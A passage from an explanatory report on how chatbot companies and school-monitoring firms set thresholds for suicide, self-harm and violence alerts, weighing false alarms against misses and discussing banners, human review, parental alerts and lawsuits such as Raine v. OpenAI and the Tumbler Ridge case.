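Let p be the probability that a message is a true case, C_FN the cost of a miss and C_FP the cost of a false alarm. If the system flags the message, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

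p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

For a helpline banner, a company might decide that a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless banner. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (1 + 99), or 1%. An unnecessary message to a relative does more damage, so the company might decide that a miss is only three times as bad, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (1 + 3), or 25%. The company needs a separate threshold for each response because it should show the banner to a user whose message has a 5% chance of being a true case, but should not contact that user's family.

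C_FN should be set at the good that the response would have done, not at the value of a life, which would justify almost any number of false alarms. For example, a banner that a user has already dismissed three times today will probably achieve little the fourth time, so leaving it out does little harm, even if the user is in great danger.

Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, similarly argue that in clinics there is often no universally best threshold, because clinicians and patients weigh missed cases and false alarms differently. For instance, a clinician might use a higher threshold for referring someone who has strong support at home. A chatbot company seldom knows enough about a user's life to make such adjustments.

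The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from an existing threshold how bad a miss is assumed to be relative to a false alarm. *Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model for people in New South Wales who receive treatment for opioid dependence. With the threshold set at a 0.15% chance of self-harm or suicide within 30 days, the model flagged about 5,160 of 28,000 people each month for screening or preventive help. If the model's probabilities are accurate, this threshold implies that one miss is as bad as 666 unnecessary screenings. That may be reasonable if the people flagged are offered a talk with a nurse, but it would be indefensible if they were compulsorily admitted to hospital.

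The rule applies to each message separately, so the threshold can be too low even when overall precision is good. The next table shows an invented classifier at three settings, again for a million messages with 500 true cases. Seyedsalehi and Fazel recommend net benefit for judging whether a model is useful. Here it equals the number of cases caught minus C_FP ÷ C_FN times the number of false alarms.

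| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Cases caught | False alarms | Net benefit if a miss is 99 times as costly | Net benefit if a miss is 3 times as costly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 80% | 0.1% | 400 | 1,000 | 390 | 67 |
| Middle | 90% | 0.3% | 450 | 3,000 | 420 | −550 |
| Sensitive | 99% | 0.8% | 495 | 8,000 | 414 | −2,172 |

Moving from the middle to the sensitive setting catches 45 more people but adds 5,000 false alarms, or 111 for each extra person caught. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the change does slightly more harm than good. The sensitive setting's overall precision is still 6%, well above the 1% threshold, because it includes the easy cases that the classifier would have caught anyway. If a miss is three times as bad, only the strict setting is better than having no detector.

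### Why the score has to be a real probability

The cost rule requires a probability, but a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of messages with a score of 0.20 are true cases. Without calibration, a probability threshold of 1% could correspond to almost any score.

Training data is a common cause of the mismatch. Suppose that half the training messages were true cases and that the classifier's scores were accurate for that mixture. In live traffic, where one message in 2,000 is a true case, the odds need correcting:

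real odds = odds from the score × (odds of a case in traffic ÷ odds of a case in training)

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. Multiplying by 1/1,999 gives a real probability of about 0.45%, which is below even the banner's 1% threshold. That threshold corresponds to a score of about 0.95, and the 25% threshold for contacting a relative corresponds to 0.9985. A team that took the rule literally and set the threshold at a score of 0.01 would flag messages with a chance of being true cases as low as about one in 200,000.

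This mistake is easy to make, and developers of suicide prediction models rarely check for it. Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed 167 models and found that developers had artificially raised the share of cases in the training data for 41 of them, and had later adjusted only one of those back to the original share. Developers had assessed calibration for just 15 of the 167. Most studies report AUROC instead, which can't be used to detect the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every score were halved.

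The correction formula assumes that true cases and harmless messages look the same in training as in live traffic, which is doubtful if the training data came from simulated patients. Checking directly is safer. A team can sort live messages into bands by score, have people label a random sample from each band, and count the true cases. If 1,000 messages from one band include 10 true cases, the probability in that band is about 1%, with a margin of error from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. The team can then set the banner's threshold at that band, whatever the raw score is. It should repeat the check whenever the users change, such as after the company launches a version for teenagers, because the same score may correspond to a different probability.

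### Thresholds hidden in a prompt

Many LLM detectors answer yes or no without giving a score. Their threshold is implicit and depends on the model and the wording of its instructions.

*aipsy-judge* (2026) compared three LLM judges on the same 3,000 items. Claude flagged a crisis in 16.2% of them, Gemini in 12.0% and GPT-5 in 10.7%. All three gave the same answer on all but 204 items, and pairwise kappa ranged from 0.73 to 0.90. The judges therefore mostly agreed on which items contained signs of a crisis but applied different thresholds. A company that replaced GPT-5 with Claude could get about 50% more flags without changing its policy. Agreement among models doesn't show whether the extra flags are correct, so the company would have to measure recall and precision again after every change of model.

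*aipsy-judge* compares the crisis flag to a smoke alarm and argues that its errors "run the safe way" because the judges tend to err towards false alarms. False alarms are the safer error if a flag only displays a banner, but not if it sends someone to the user's home.

Changing the wording of a language model's prompt can move the threshold substantially. In one study, five clinicians labeled each of 200 conversation segments from a mental-health chatbot in public use for suicide or crisis risk. Researchers then gave one language model five prompts, each more sensitive than the last, without further training. The least sensitive prompt missed 87% of true cases, the second most sensitive missed 1.1%, and the most sensitive missed none. The model took less than a second on average, fast enough to check every turn of a live conversation.

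False alarms rose as the misses fell. This is unavoidable, and a recall of 100% is not impressive by itself, because a program that flagged everything would also reach it. The test was also small, with only 200 segments. At least 87 of them must have been true cases for a recall of 98.9% to be possible, so at most 113 were harmless. A detector that raised no false alarms on those 113 could still have a real false-positive rate of up to about 2.6%, which would mean 26,000 false alarms in a million messages. Researchers can tell from a dataset of this size that a prompt catches most cases, but not whether it is usable on ordinary traffic.

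The model tended to err on segments where the clinicians had disagreed with each other. The researchers concluded that most of the errors reflect uncertainty that no model could remove. That is probably true of some errors, but the chatbot might well be able to settle a case by asking a follow-up question, even when five clinicians could not settle it from the text alone.

One proposed solution is an "emergency mode". A cautious detector runs independently of the chatbot, and when it detects possible risk, the chatbot continues the conversation under stricter safety rules. In terms of the cost rule, this reduces the harm from each false alarm rather than the number of false alarms. A novelist who triggers the mode by mistake gets more careful responses for a while, but no stranger reads the manuscript. False alarms still do some harm, because a chatbot that keeps treating fiction as a crisis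 is tiresome and may teach people to ignore its warnings.

### What false alarms have cost in schools

Schools provide some of the best evidence on false alarms, because public-records laws let journalists count them. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reported an Associated Press analysis of alerts from Gaggle, whose software scans what students write on school accounts and devices. Over ten months, the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts. Officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. One student said the software had flagged her because a friend's college essay she was editing contained the words "mental health". District officials said they later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts. They also said the software had detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence.

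A precision of a little over a third is far better than the 6% in the chatbot example. But Gaggle's staff look at a screenshot before the company alerts a school, so these false alarms remained even after human review. Many competitors may not have this step. O'Daffer and Bloss (2025), in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, examined the websites of 14 school-monitoring companies and found that 10 reported using AI to flag students' activity, but only 6 reported having a team of people to review it.

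Most false alarms end with an awkward conversation, but a few end much worse. In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke about killing Mexicans, which she had typed in a chat after friends teased her by calling her Mexican. According to her mother, she was strip-searched and spent the night in a jail cell. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest and 20 days at an alternative school. Gaggle's chief executive said the school hadn't used the software for its intended purpose, which is to find early warning signs before a problem reaches the police. But Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately, so a threshold low enough to start a conversation with a student had in effect become the threshold for an arrest.

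The risk is harder to assess when the response is medical. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, about one for every seven alerts. The count doesn't show how many of these children may have been in great danger. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very large number of children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging. A correct flag can therefore still do harm if the response is badly chosen.

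### People who stop confiding

Monitoring can also make people hide the signs it is meant to find. *'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) quotes a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who considered the monitoring software Gaggle good at catching suicide and self-harm but said that "students find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". In Oklahoma, a student who learned about the software stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, because she was too scared.

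In one year, Gaggle sent the Vancouver district alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly 10% of enrolment. The share was about one in four at the district's arts school, perhaps because its students write more fiction. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. At least six students in the district may have been outed to school officials. The district also accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents without removing the names. Every flag creates a record that someone may later expose, so false alarms put privacy at risk even if nobody acts on them.

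This problem may be worse for chatbots than for schools. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) notes that people who use language models for mental health support often give privacy, or the illusion of it, and freedom from stigma as their reasons. If false alarms drive away users who would otherwise have described a plan, a lower threshold could mean the system finds fewer people. Measured recall wouldn't show this loss, because it includes only the risk that people still express.

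The evidence for this effect is mostly anecdotal, and some anecdotes contradict it. A former superintendent near Seattle described a middle school student, possibly a trafficking victim, who knew that staff could read what they typed and used the software to ask for help. A 2023 study by the research organisation RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks from AI monitoring in schools.

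### Reviewers who stop paying attention

Someone who reads mostly false alarms may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. Seyedsalehi and Fazel mention this danger, which they call "alarm fatigue", but give no data on it, so its effect on people who review chatbot conversations is a guess.

At a precision of 6%, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right 94% of the time. Suppose the reviewers are more careful but still dismiss one true case in ten. At the sensitive setting in the earlier table, they receive 495 true cases, and about 445 of those get help. At the middle setting, they would receive 450 true cases and 5,000 fewer false alarms. If the lighter load kept them attentive enough to catch all 450, the less sensitive setting would help more people.

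However, responding to a false alarm can still be worthwhile. *Development of an early-warning system for high-risk patients for suicide attempt* found that most of the patients its model wrongly flagged had many strong risk factors, and recommended offering them help anyway. A counsellor in the Vancouver district likewise said that alerts gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. A false alarm may do almost no harm when the response is a friendly conversation with someone who is struggling.

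### What misses cost

Missed cases are harder to count than false alarms because they never appear in the queue of flags, whereas a student wrongly called to the principal's office can complain. A company that adjusts its threshold in response to complaints will therefore tend to set it too high, at least until a death reveals a miss.

In August 2025, OpenAI admitted that its classifier had underestimated the severity of some content, and said it was tuning its thresholds "so protections trigger when they should". The post referred to "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises. This classifier controls what ChatGPT may show, so we can't infer from the admission how often OpenAI fails to flag a user at risk. But a detector that flags users could underestimate severity in the same way.

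Whether lowering the threshold is the right fix depends on which scores are too low. If a classifier gives every message half the score it should, halving the threshold solves the problem. If it underestimates only some kinds of message, such as hints and slang, a threshold low enough to catch them will also cause false alarms on other kinds of message. Adding the missed messages to the training data would be better. No threshold will help if the harm is missing from the category scheme. OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they can drive around the clock. At the time, ChatGPT might have failed to recognise the danger.

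The harm from a missed case also depends on what other help the user gets. In the Ash audit by Stamatis and colleagues, the chatbot had offered crisis resources in nearly all the confirmed misses. A banner would have added little, so these misses did fairly little harm. They would have been much more serious if the classifier had been meant to alert a person, since a helpline number from a chatbot can't replace someone who calls or visits.

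Catching more cases likewise helps little if nobody can respond. Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the RAND study, told Bryan and Lurye that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors. The Vancouver district's contract with Gaggle cost $328,036 for three years, about the same as employing one extra counsellor.

### The dispute over suicide prediction

Models that predict suicide from medical records also have low precision, and doctors and statisticians have argued about this for years. A 2019 review by Belsher and colleagues is central to the argument. According to *Suicide and the agent–host–environment triad*, the review covered 17 prediction models and found them relatively poor at identifying future suicides, despite good results on internal tests. *Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt*, which appears to describe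 the same review, reports that most of the models had an overall accuracy of at least 80% but a precision of 1% or less.

Spittal and colleagues show how much of this comes from prevalence. They use the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate, as in the cascade calculation. The machine-learning models in their review had average ratios of 6.5 to 9.9. The table gives the precision they calculated for a ratio of 10, slightly above those averages, and for a ratio of 50.

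| Outcome and population | Rate per year | Precision at a ratio of 10 | Precision at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

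Precision looks acceptable only where the outcome is common, and these rates cover a whole year. Clinicians most need to know about the next few days or weeks, when far fewer people will come to harm. About 6.5% of patients harm themselves within a year of leaving a psychiatric hospital, but only 2.1% do so within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, only 30% of flags for that shorter period would be correct. The detector in the chatbot example has a likelihood ratio of about 124 but a precision of only 6%.

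Seyedsalehi and Fazel reply that the test should be whether acting on the flags does more good than harm, not precision. They cite an economic study of primary care in the United States. It found that a programme of safety planning and phone calls would be cost-effective if as few as 0.8% of the flagged patients went on to attempt suicide, or if 0.07% died by suicide. For cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, the required figures rose to 1.7% and 0.2%. At 0.8%, 124 people get a phone call they didn't need for each one who would have attempted suicide. The figures follow the cost rule, since the more expensive response has a higher threshold, but an economic analysis may leave out harms such as lost trust.

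They would also prefer models to give each patient a probability instead of a label of high or low risk, since two people on either side of a threshold may be in almost equal danger. One such model, OxSATS, estimates the risk of suicide in the year after hospital treatment for self-harm. Its developers used Swedish records of more than 37,000 people, and its probabilities were reasonably well calibrated on data not used to develop it. Fazel helped to develop the model, so he is not neutral, but the argument about costs doesn't depend on his model being good.

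Spittal and colleagues object to using a threshold to decide who gets a follow-up programme after self-harm, though they accept that such programmes can be cost-effective. In a simulation they discuss, a contact and follow-up programme was cost-effective even if the test found only 17% of cases. The other 83% would get nothing, although many of them could have benefited. Spittal and colleagues recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm receive an assessment of their needs and effective aftercare, without being scored for risk.

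Their proposal is practical in a hospital, where patients have already come for help and are few enough to assess one by one. A chatbot company can copy it only for responses that take almost no resources, such as a permanent link to a helpline. The company still needs a threshold for any response that requires a person's time. The economic studies offer limited help in choosing one because they depend on assumptions about how much good the response does. Seyedsalehi and Fazel wrote in 2024 that they knew of no study that had measured whether using any suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

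## Choosing what happens after a flag

A false alarm can annoy a user for a second or lead to a phone call from a frightened parent, depending on what the company does with the flag. The table orders six responses by how much each would burden a user who was never in danger, and gives a suggested evidence requirement for each.

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|
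| A more careful reply | A stiff or slightly off-topic answer | Any hint of risk, even an ambiguous one or one from an earlier chat |
| A helpline banner | A notice to dismiss | A message about suicide or self-harm that has some chance of concerning the user |
| A switch to another model | A change of tone, and perhaps a slower answer | Signs of distress in the current conversation |
| Human review | A stranger reads a private conversation | Signs that the user, not a character or a friend, may be in serious danger soon |
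| A message to a chosen contact | Someone the user knows learns of a crisis that never happened | A reviewer's agreement that the danger is serious and current |
| An alert to a parent | Someone with power over the user learns of it | The same, and no sign that the parent is part of the danger |

A classifier's score is enough for the first three responses, but the last three need facts that the score doesn't contain, such as whom the message is about, when the harm might happen and who would receive the alert. More than one response can apply to the same conversation. A user with a plan for tonight should get a careful reply and a helpline number immediately, while a reviewer reads the conversation.

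At the 6% precision of the earlier chatbot example, there are about 16 false alarms for each true case. If each flag only shows a banner that takes five seconds to dismiss, 16 users lose 80 seconds in total and one person in danger sees a helpline number. Under the cost rule, that banner can be worth showing even though most flags are false. For each true case, staff who review the same flags would read about 16 harmless private conversations, and a system that messages relatives automatically would needlessly frighten about 16 families.

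### A more careful reply

Saltz and Leibowicz raise the idea that chatbots could act like people trained in QPR (question, persuade, refer), a method that teaches the public to ask directly about suicide, persuade the person to accept help and refer them to it. A direct question suits uncertain cases. The user who wrote "going to kill myself" about a third budget meeting can say no, and someone who says yes has given the classifier much better evidence than the original message did.

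False alarms at this level make replies needlessly cautious. Anthropic measures how often Claude refuses harmless requests on the subject, such as questions about suicide prevention research. For the models it offered in late 2025, the rate was at most 0.075%, and the same models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages that showed clear risk. In simulated longer conversations, however, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, which is a good reason not to rely on the reply alone.

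### Anthropic's helpline banner

Anthropic designed the classifier behind Claude's banner to flag possible suicidal ideation, fiction about it, and requests for advice on helping someone else in distress. Flagging a worried friend is therefore correct, which makes sense because helplines also advise friends and relatives.

The banner shows helpline numbers for the user's location, supplied by ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of verified helplines in more than 170 countries. Anthropic later added a link to a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental health tools. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes it as a five-minute exercise in which users write down their own warning signs, what helps them cope, whom they can contact and how to make their surroundings safer. The link fills a gap, since Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call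 988 is not a safety plan. But the banner matters most when people feel unsteady, which makes it harder to make a good plan.

Users can dismiss the banner, and their choice doesn't affect their account. Anthropic says it would rather offer help to people who don't need it than miss someone who does. Once the banner has appeared, it stays hidden for about two hours. This keeps false alarms tolerable, because a horror writer who sets off twenty flags in ninety minutes sees only one banner.

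The pause also means that a false alarm can block a later banner that is needed. Suppose the writer sees the banner at nine o'clock because of a scene in a novel, and at half past ten types something despairing about their own life. If the pause applies to every flag, no banner appears the second time. A company could avoid this by letting a much higher score override the pause.

Under Anthropic's published protocol, staff assess the "specificity and imminency" of suicide risk when Anthropic learns of a concern outside its normal automated detection, for example from a user's report or a third party. These criteria don't control the banner. Anthropic doesn't publish how specific or imminent the risk has to be, or what its staff may do next. Using the criteria only for staff review is sensible, because a banner is worth showing even when the user has mentioned no plan or date, but a person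 should need both before doing anything about a named user.

### Switching to another model

In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive messages to a model other than the one the user had picked. The company's reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), was that GPT-5's thinking model applies safety guidelines more consistently. The switch is temporary and happens message by message, and ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*, it still provoked what Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called "strong reactions". People who confide in a chatbot may notice at once when its manner changes, and someone in distress may take the change as a rejection, so switching models should require stronger evidence of risk than showing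 a banner.

A new model also has to continue from the old one's replies. Anthropic tested something close to this by having newer Claude models continue real conversations about suicide, self-harm and other mental health struggles that older models had begun, sometimes badly. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 only 36%. Switching models can correct a conversation that has gone wrong, but only if the new model is good at departing from earlier replies, and a company can't infer that from how well it handles new conversations.

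### How many reviewers a threshold needs

Human review is the first response on the list that takes staff time, so the threshold also sets the size of the team:

reviewers on duty = flags per hour × minutes per flag ÷ 60

If each flag takes ten minutes to review, one reviewer can handle six an hour, so 60 flags an hour require ten reviewers on duty and 600 require a hundred. The next table applies this rate to the invented classifier from the discussion of thresholds, for a service with a million messages a day, 500 of them true cases. It assumes that reviewers read every flag separately and that each employee spends 35 hours a week reviewing, so keeping one reviewer on duty day and night takes 4.8 employees.

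| Setting | Flags per day | Flags per hour | Reviewers on duty | Employees | Review hours per additional case found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Strict | 1,400 | 58 | 10 | 48 | 0.6 |
| Middle | 3,450 | 144 | 24 | 115 | 6.8 |
| Sensitive | 8,495 | 354 | 59 | 283 | 18.7 |

The sensitive setting needs six times as many reviewers as the strict setting, and each of the 45 cases it finds that the middle setting misses takes almost 19 hours of reading. A company that can afford 283 reviewers might save more people by using the middle setting and having the other 168 reviewers follow up on the cases it finds.

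These numbers hold only if flags arrive evenly, which they won't. If 24 reviewers can handle 144 flags an hour and 180 arrive, the queue grows by 36 an hour. After four hours it holds 144 flags, and a new one waits an hour. The team can either keep spare capacity for busy evenings or sort the queue by urgency. It should also group flags by user, since twenty flags from one person in one night are a single case to review.

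OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If 0.15% of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated in 2025, that is about 1.35 million people a week. Reading one conversation from each, at ten minutes per conversation, would occupy about 1,340 reviewers around the clock, even with no false alarms. OpenAI describes its review team as small, so it must either require much stronger evidence than an explicit sign before a person reviews a conversation, or limit review to users for whom it has someone to notify.

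### Trusted Contact

The adult feature that OpenAI launched in May 2026 is called Trusted Contact, and OpenAI describes it as follows:

1. A user aged 18 or over names one adult in the ChatGPT settings.
2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept it. If they decline, the user can choose someone else.
3. After a flag, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin.
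4. Reviewers read the case, which OpenAI aims to finish in under an hour.
5. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short notice by email, text message or in the app. It explains only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, asks them to check in and links to expert guidance. It contains no details or transcripts of the chat.

The user can change or remove the contact at any time, and the contact can withdraw.

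A false alarm does much less harm here than in most systems that alert a third party, because the user picked the recipient, the recipient agreed, and the notice reveals little. The warning in step 3 also gives the user a chance to call the contact and explain before the notice arrives. OpenAI doesn't say whether the user can stop a notice once review has begun, for example by removing the contact.

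The design has drawbacks for people who really are in danger. An hour is quick for human review, but someone at risk may mean to act within minutes, so ChatGPT still has to point to emergency services and helplines straight away. The hour also doesn't include any delay before the classifier raised the flag or the time before the contact looks at their phone. Because the notice omits details, the contact can't tell whether the user has a plan for tonight or a vague wish to be dead. Adding one word about urgency would help the contact and reduce the user's privacy only slightly.

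The most isolated users may have nobody to name, and others must set up the feature before they need it, so it can't be the main safeguard for adults.

### Alerts to parents

Parental alerts came first, announced after the family of a teenager who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. The company's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains the design. Either the parent or the teenager can ask to link their accounts, and the other has to accept. If the system then detects possible self-harm, a small trained team reviews the situation. If the reviewers see signs of "acute distress", OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push alert, unless the parent has opted out. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but OpenAI tells the parent.

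OpenAI accepted in advance that some alerts would be false, because it thought it better to act and let a parent step in than to stay silent. It promised to share only what a parent needs to keep the teenager safe. It was still working out when to contact emergency services, for instance if a life was in imminent danger and no parent could be reached. At launch, MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen’s death* reported that alerts would probably arrive hours after the conversation.

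The adult version gives the user more control than the teenage version. An adult can choose any willing adult as the contact and gets a warning before a notice goes out. A teenager's alert goes to the linked parent, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention warning the teenager first. A false alarm does more damage to trust in the teenage version, because the teenager may learn of it from an upset parent. But a parent can often do more than a friend, such as staying with the teenager overnight or driving them to a hospital.

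Other alerts have followed. *Meta will alert parents to teens' self-harm chats with AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta would notify parents if a teenager discussed suicide or self-harm with its chatbot. The same month, *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported that OpenAI would also tell parents with linked accounts when their children broke its rules on violence. These alerts may not always arrive when they should. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute found serious gaps in ChatGPT's alerts in October 2026, though OpenAI disputes the findings.

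### When the parent is the danger

Suppose a 15-year-old writes, "He hit me again tonight. If I have to stay in this house I'm going to end it." The classifier flags the message, the reviewer agrees, and the alert goes to the father, who is the one hitting the child. The child may now be in more danger than before, although every step worked. Better precision can't prevent this, because the flag was correct. Alerting the parents may also endanger a teenager who is in despair about being gay in a family that would throw them out.

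Saltz and Leibowicz list how to balance teenagers' privacy against parents' rights among the field's open questions. They also report that some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear the consequences, especially being hospitalized against their will. A teenager who expects a parent to beat them after an alert has an even stronger reason to keep quiet. There seem to be no figures on how often alerts have reached an abusive parent.

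Reviewers could look for signs of abuse before they send an alert, and connect the teenager with a crisis service instead if they find any. California's new act makes such an exception for imminent threats, but OpenAI's 2025 announcement mentions none. The check is hard to do well because plenty of teenagers in safe homes write that they hate their parents. A reviewer who took every complaint as a sign of abuse would withhold alerts from families that could have helped. Reviewers should look for fear, violence or threats, and should not withhold an alert because of ordinary conflict.

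A teenager could also name a second adult in advance, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, to receive the alert when the conversation suggests danger at home. This would keep the best part of Trusted Contact, which is that users choose who is alerted. It wouldn't help a child whose parents control whom they name, and an adult with a controlling partner could face the same pressure when choosing a contact.

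### Whether banners and alerts help

There is no good evidence yet that a chatbot's helpline banner or an alert to a parent or friend prevents suicide or self-harm. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports in its announcements how many people contacted a helpline after seeing a banner, how many alerts went out, or what happened afterwards.

Anthropic's help page mentions studies showing that crisis counselling reduces distress, but these studies concern people who reached a counsellor. A banner helps only if the user acts on it. Suppose one in twenty people in danger who see the banner contact a helpline. A detector that finds 495 of 500 true cases would lead to about 25 contacts. Finding the other five would add 0.25 contacts on average, while a banner that persuaded one in ten would add about 25. Once recall is high, improving the response to a flag probably does more good than improving the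 classifier.

In a "warm handoff", a provider connects a patient directly with the next source of care. Saltz and Leibowicz cite a finding that warm handoffs work significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety. A banner is an electronic referral, and it is still unclear whether a chatbot can do anything like a warm handoff, perhaps by opening a chat with a counsellor in the same window.

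Some evidence supports giving a more careful reply. Areias and colleagues found that crisis guidance greatly improved chatbots' answers to simulated patients, as graded by psychologists, but nobody measured whether a real person was safer. The case for Trusted Contact is based on research showing that social connection protects against suicide. This research supports the idea behind the feature, but it doesn't show that an emailed notice creates that connection.

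Companies could learn more without withholding help from anyone by randomly showing users one of two banners and comparing how many people follow the link. Clicks are an imperfect measure, because someone may see the helpline's number and call it without clicking. Anthropic sends helplines nothing about its users, which protects privacy but prevents it from matching banners to calls. Helplines could partly solve this by asking callers where they found the number.

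### *Raine v. OpenAI* and flags without a response

The lawsuit that preceded the parental alerts concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that OpenAI's systems detected the danger and that the company did nothing effective in response. No court has established the claims below.

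According to the parents' *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image that Adam sent. It flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could have ended the conversations, sent them to human reviewers or directed Adam to sources of help, and that its systems never stopped a conversation.

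If these counts are right, the threshold for text was not the main problem. Even a cutoff of 90% would have produced 23 flags on one account, and a reviewer who received them as a single case could have read the worst of them in an afternoon. But scores help only if they lead to a decision. The complaint also alleges that the last photograph Adam uploaded showed his preparations, yet the moderation system scored it 0% for self-harm, despite the months of messages before it. A detector that judges each item alone could easily make that mistake.

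OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its court filing, reported by Insurance Journal (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had asked people around him for help and been ignored. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* adds that OpenAI accuses him of breaking its terms of use and disguising his intentions to get around its safeguards. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the original complaint quoted his chats selectively and that they needed context. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused OpenAI of blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

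The two sides' figures can both be accurate. ChatGPT may have recommended help more than 100 times while the moderation system flagged 377 messages. If so, the company kept repeating its mildest response as the warning signs multiplied. A rule that counts repeated flags would address this. For example, several high scores from one user within a week could send the case to a reviewer, even if no single message would have. The reviewer should read the conversation before anyone sends an alert, because a novelist can also produce twenty flags a week.

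People also disagree about what OpenAI should have done. The complaint notes that ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text and argues that it could have shut down conversations about suicide in the same way. Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a user in crisis may amount to abandoning them. The chatbot can refuse to discuss suicide methods and still keep talking to the user, but that would not settle the harder question of when a human should have stepped in.

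*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court order on coordinating the lawsuits against OpenAI, lists Raine and several others. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reported that the families were still pursuing their claims and that OpenAI's legal responsibility was unresolved.

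## Deciding when a threat to others goes to the police

A helpline banner does little to protect someone a user is planning to attack. If a conversation suggests such a plan, the company has to decide whether to refer the user to the police. Under the cost rule, a referral needs much stronger evidence than a banner, because a false alarm can send police to an innocent person's home.

Most of the current debate stems from a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had found the shooter's conversations eight months earlier and decided not to report them.

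### Tumbler Ridge from the flag to the lawsuits

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. Staff reviewed the account to decide whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not tell the police. After the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had made this decision because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

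On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the school before killing herself. After her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account after the ban and gave the details to the police.

The classifier therefore flagged the first account correctly, and the main dispute is about what people decided after reading the flagged conversations. A lower classifier threshold would not have changed that decision, because the case had already reached reviewers. The second account was a separate failure, since OpenAI's system for catching banned users who return missed it.

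O'Leary also wrote in the letter, dated 26 February, that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would now refer the account it banned in June. The company had begun that work with outside experts "several months ago", probably before the attack. If the new criteria were in force by then, rechecking accounts banned under the old ones might have led to a referral in time. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon asked for such a review. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that he wanted OpenAI to reassess whether each message it had flagged in the past year should be referred to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP).

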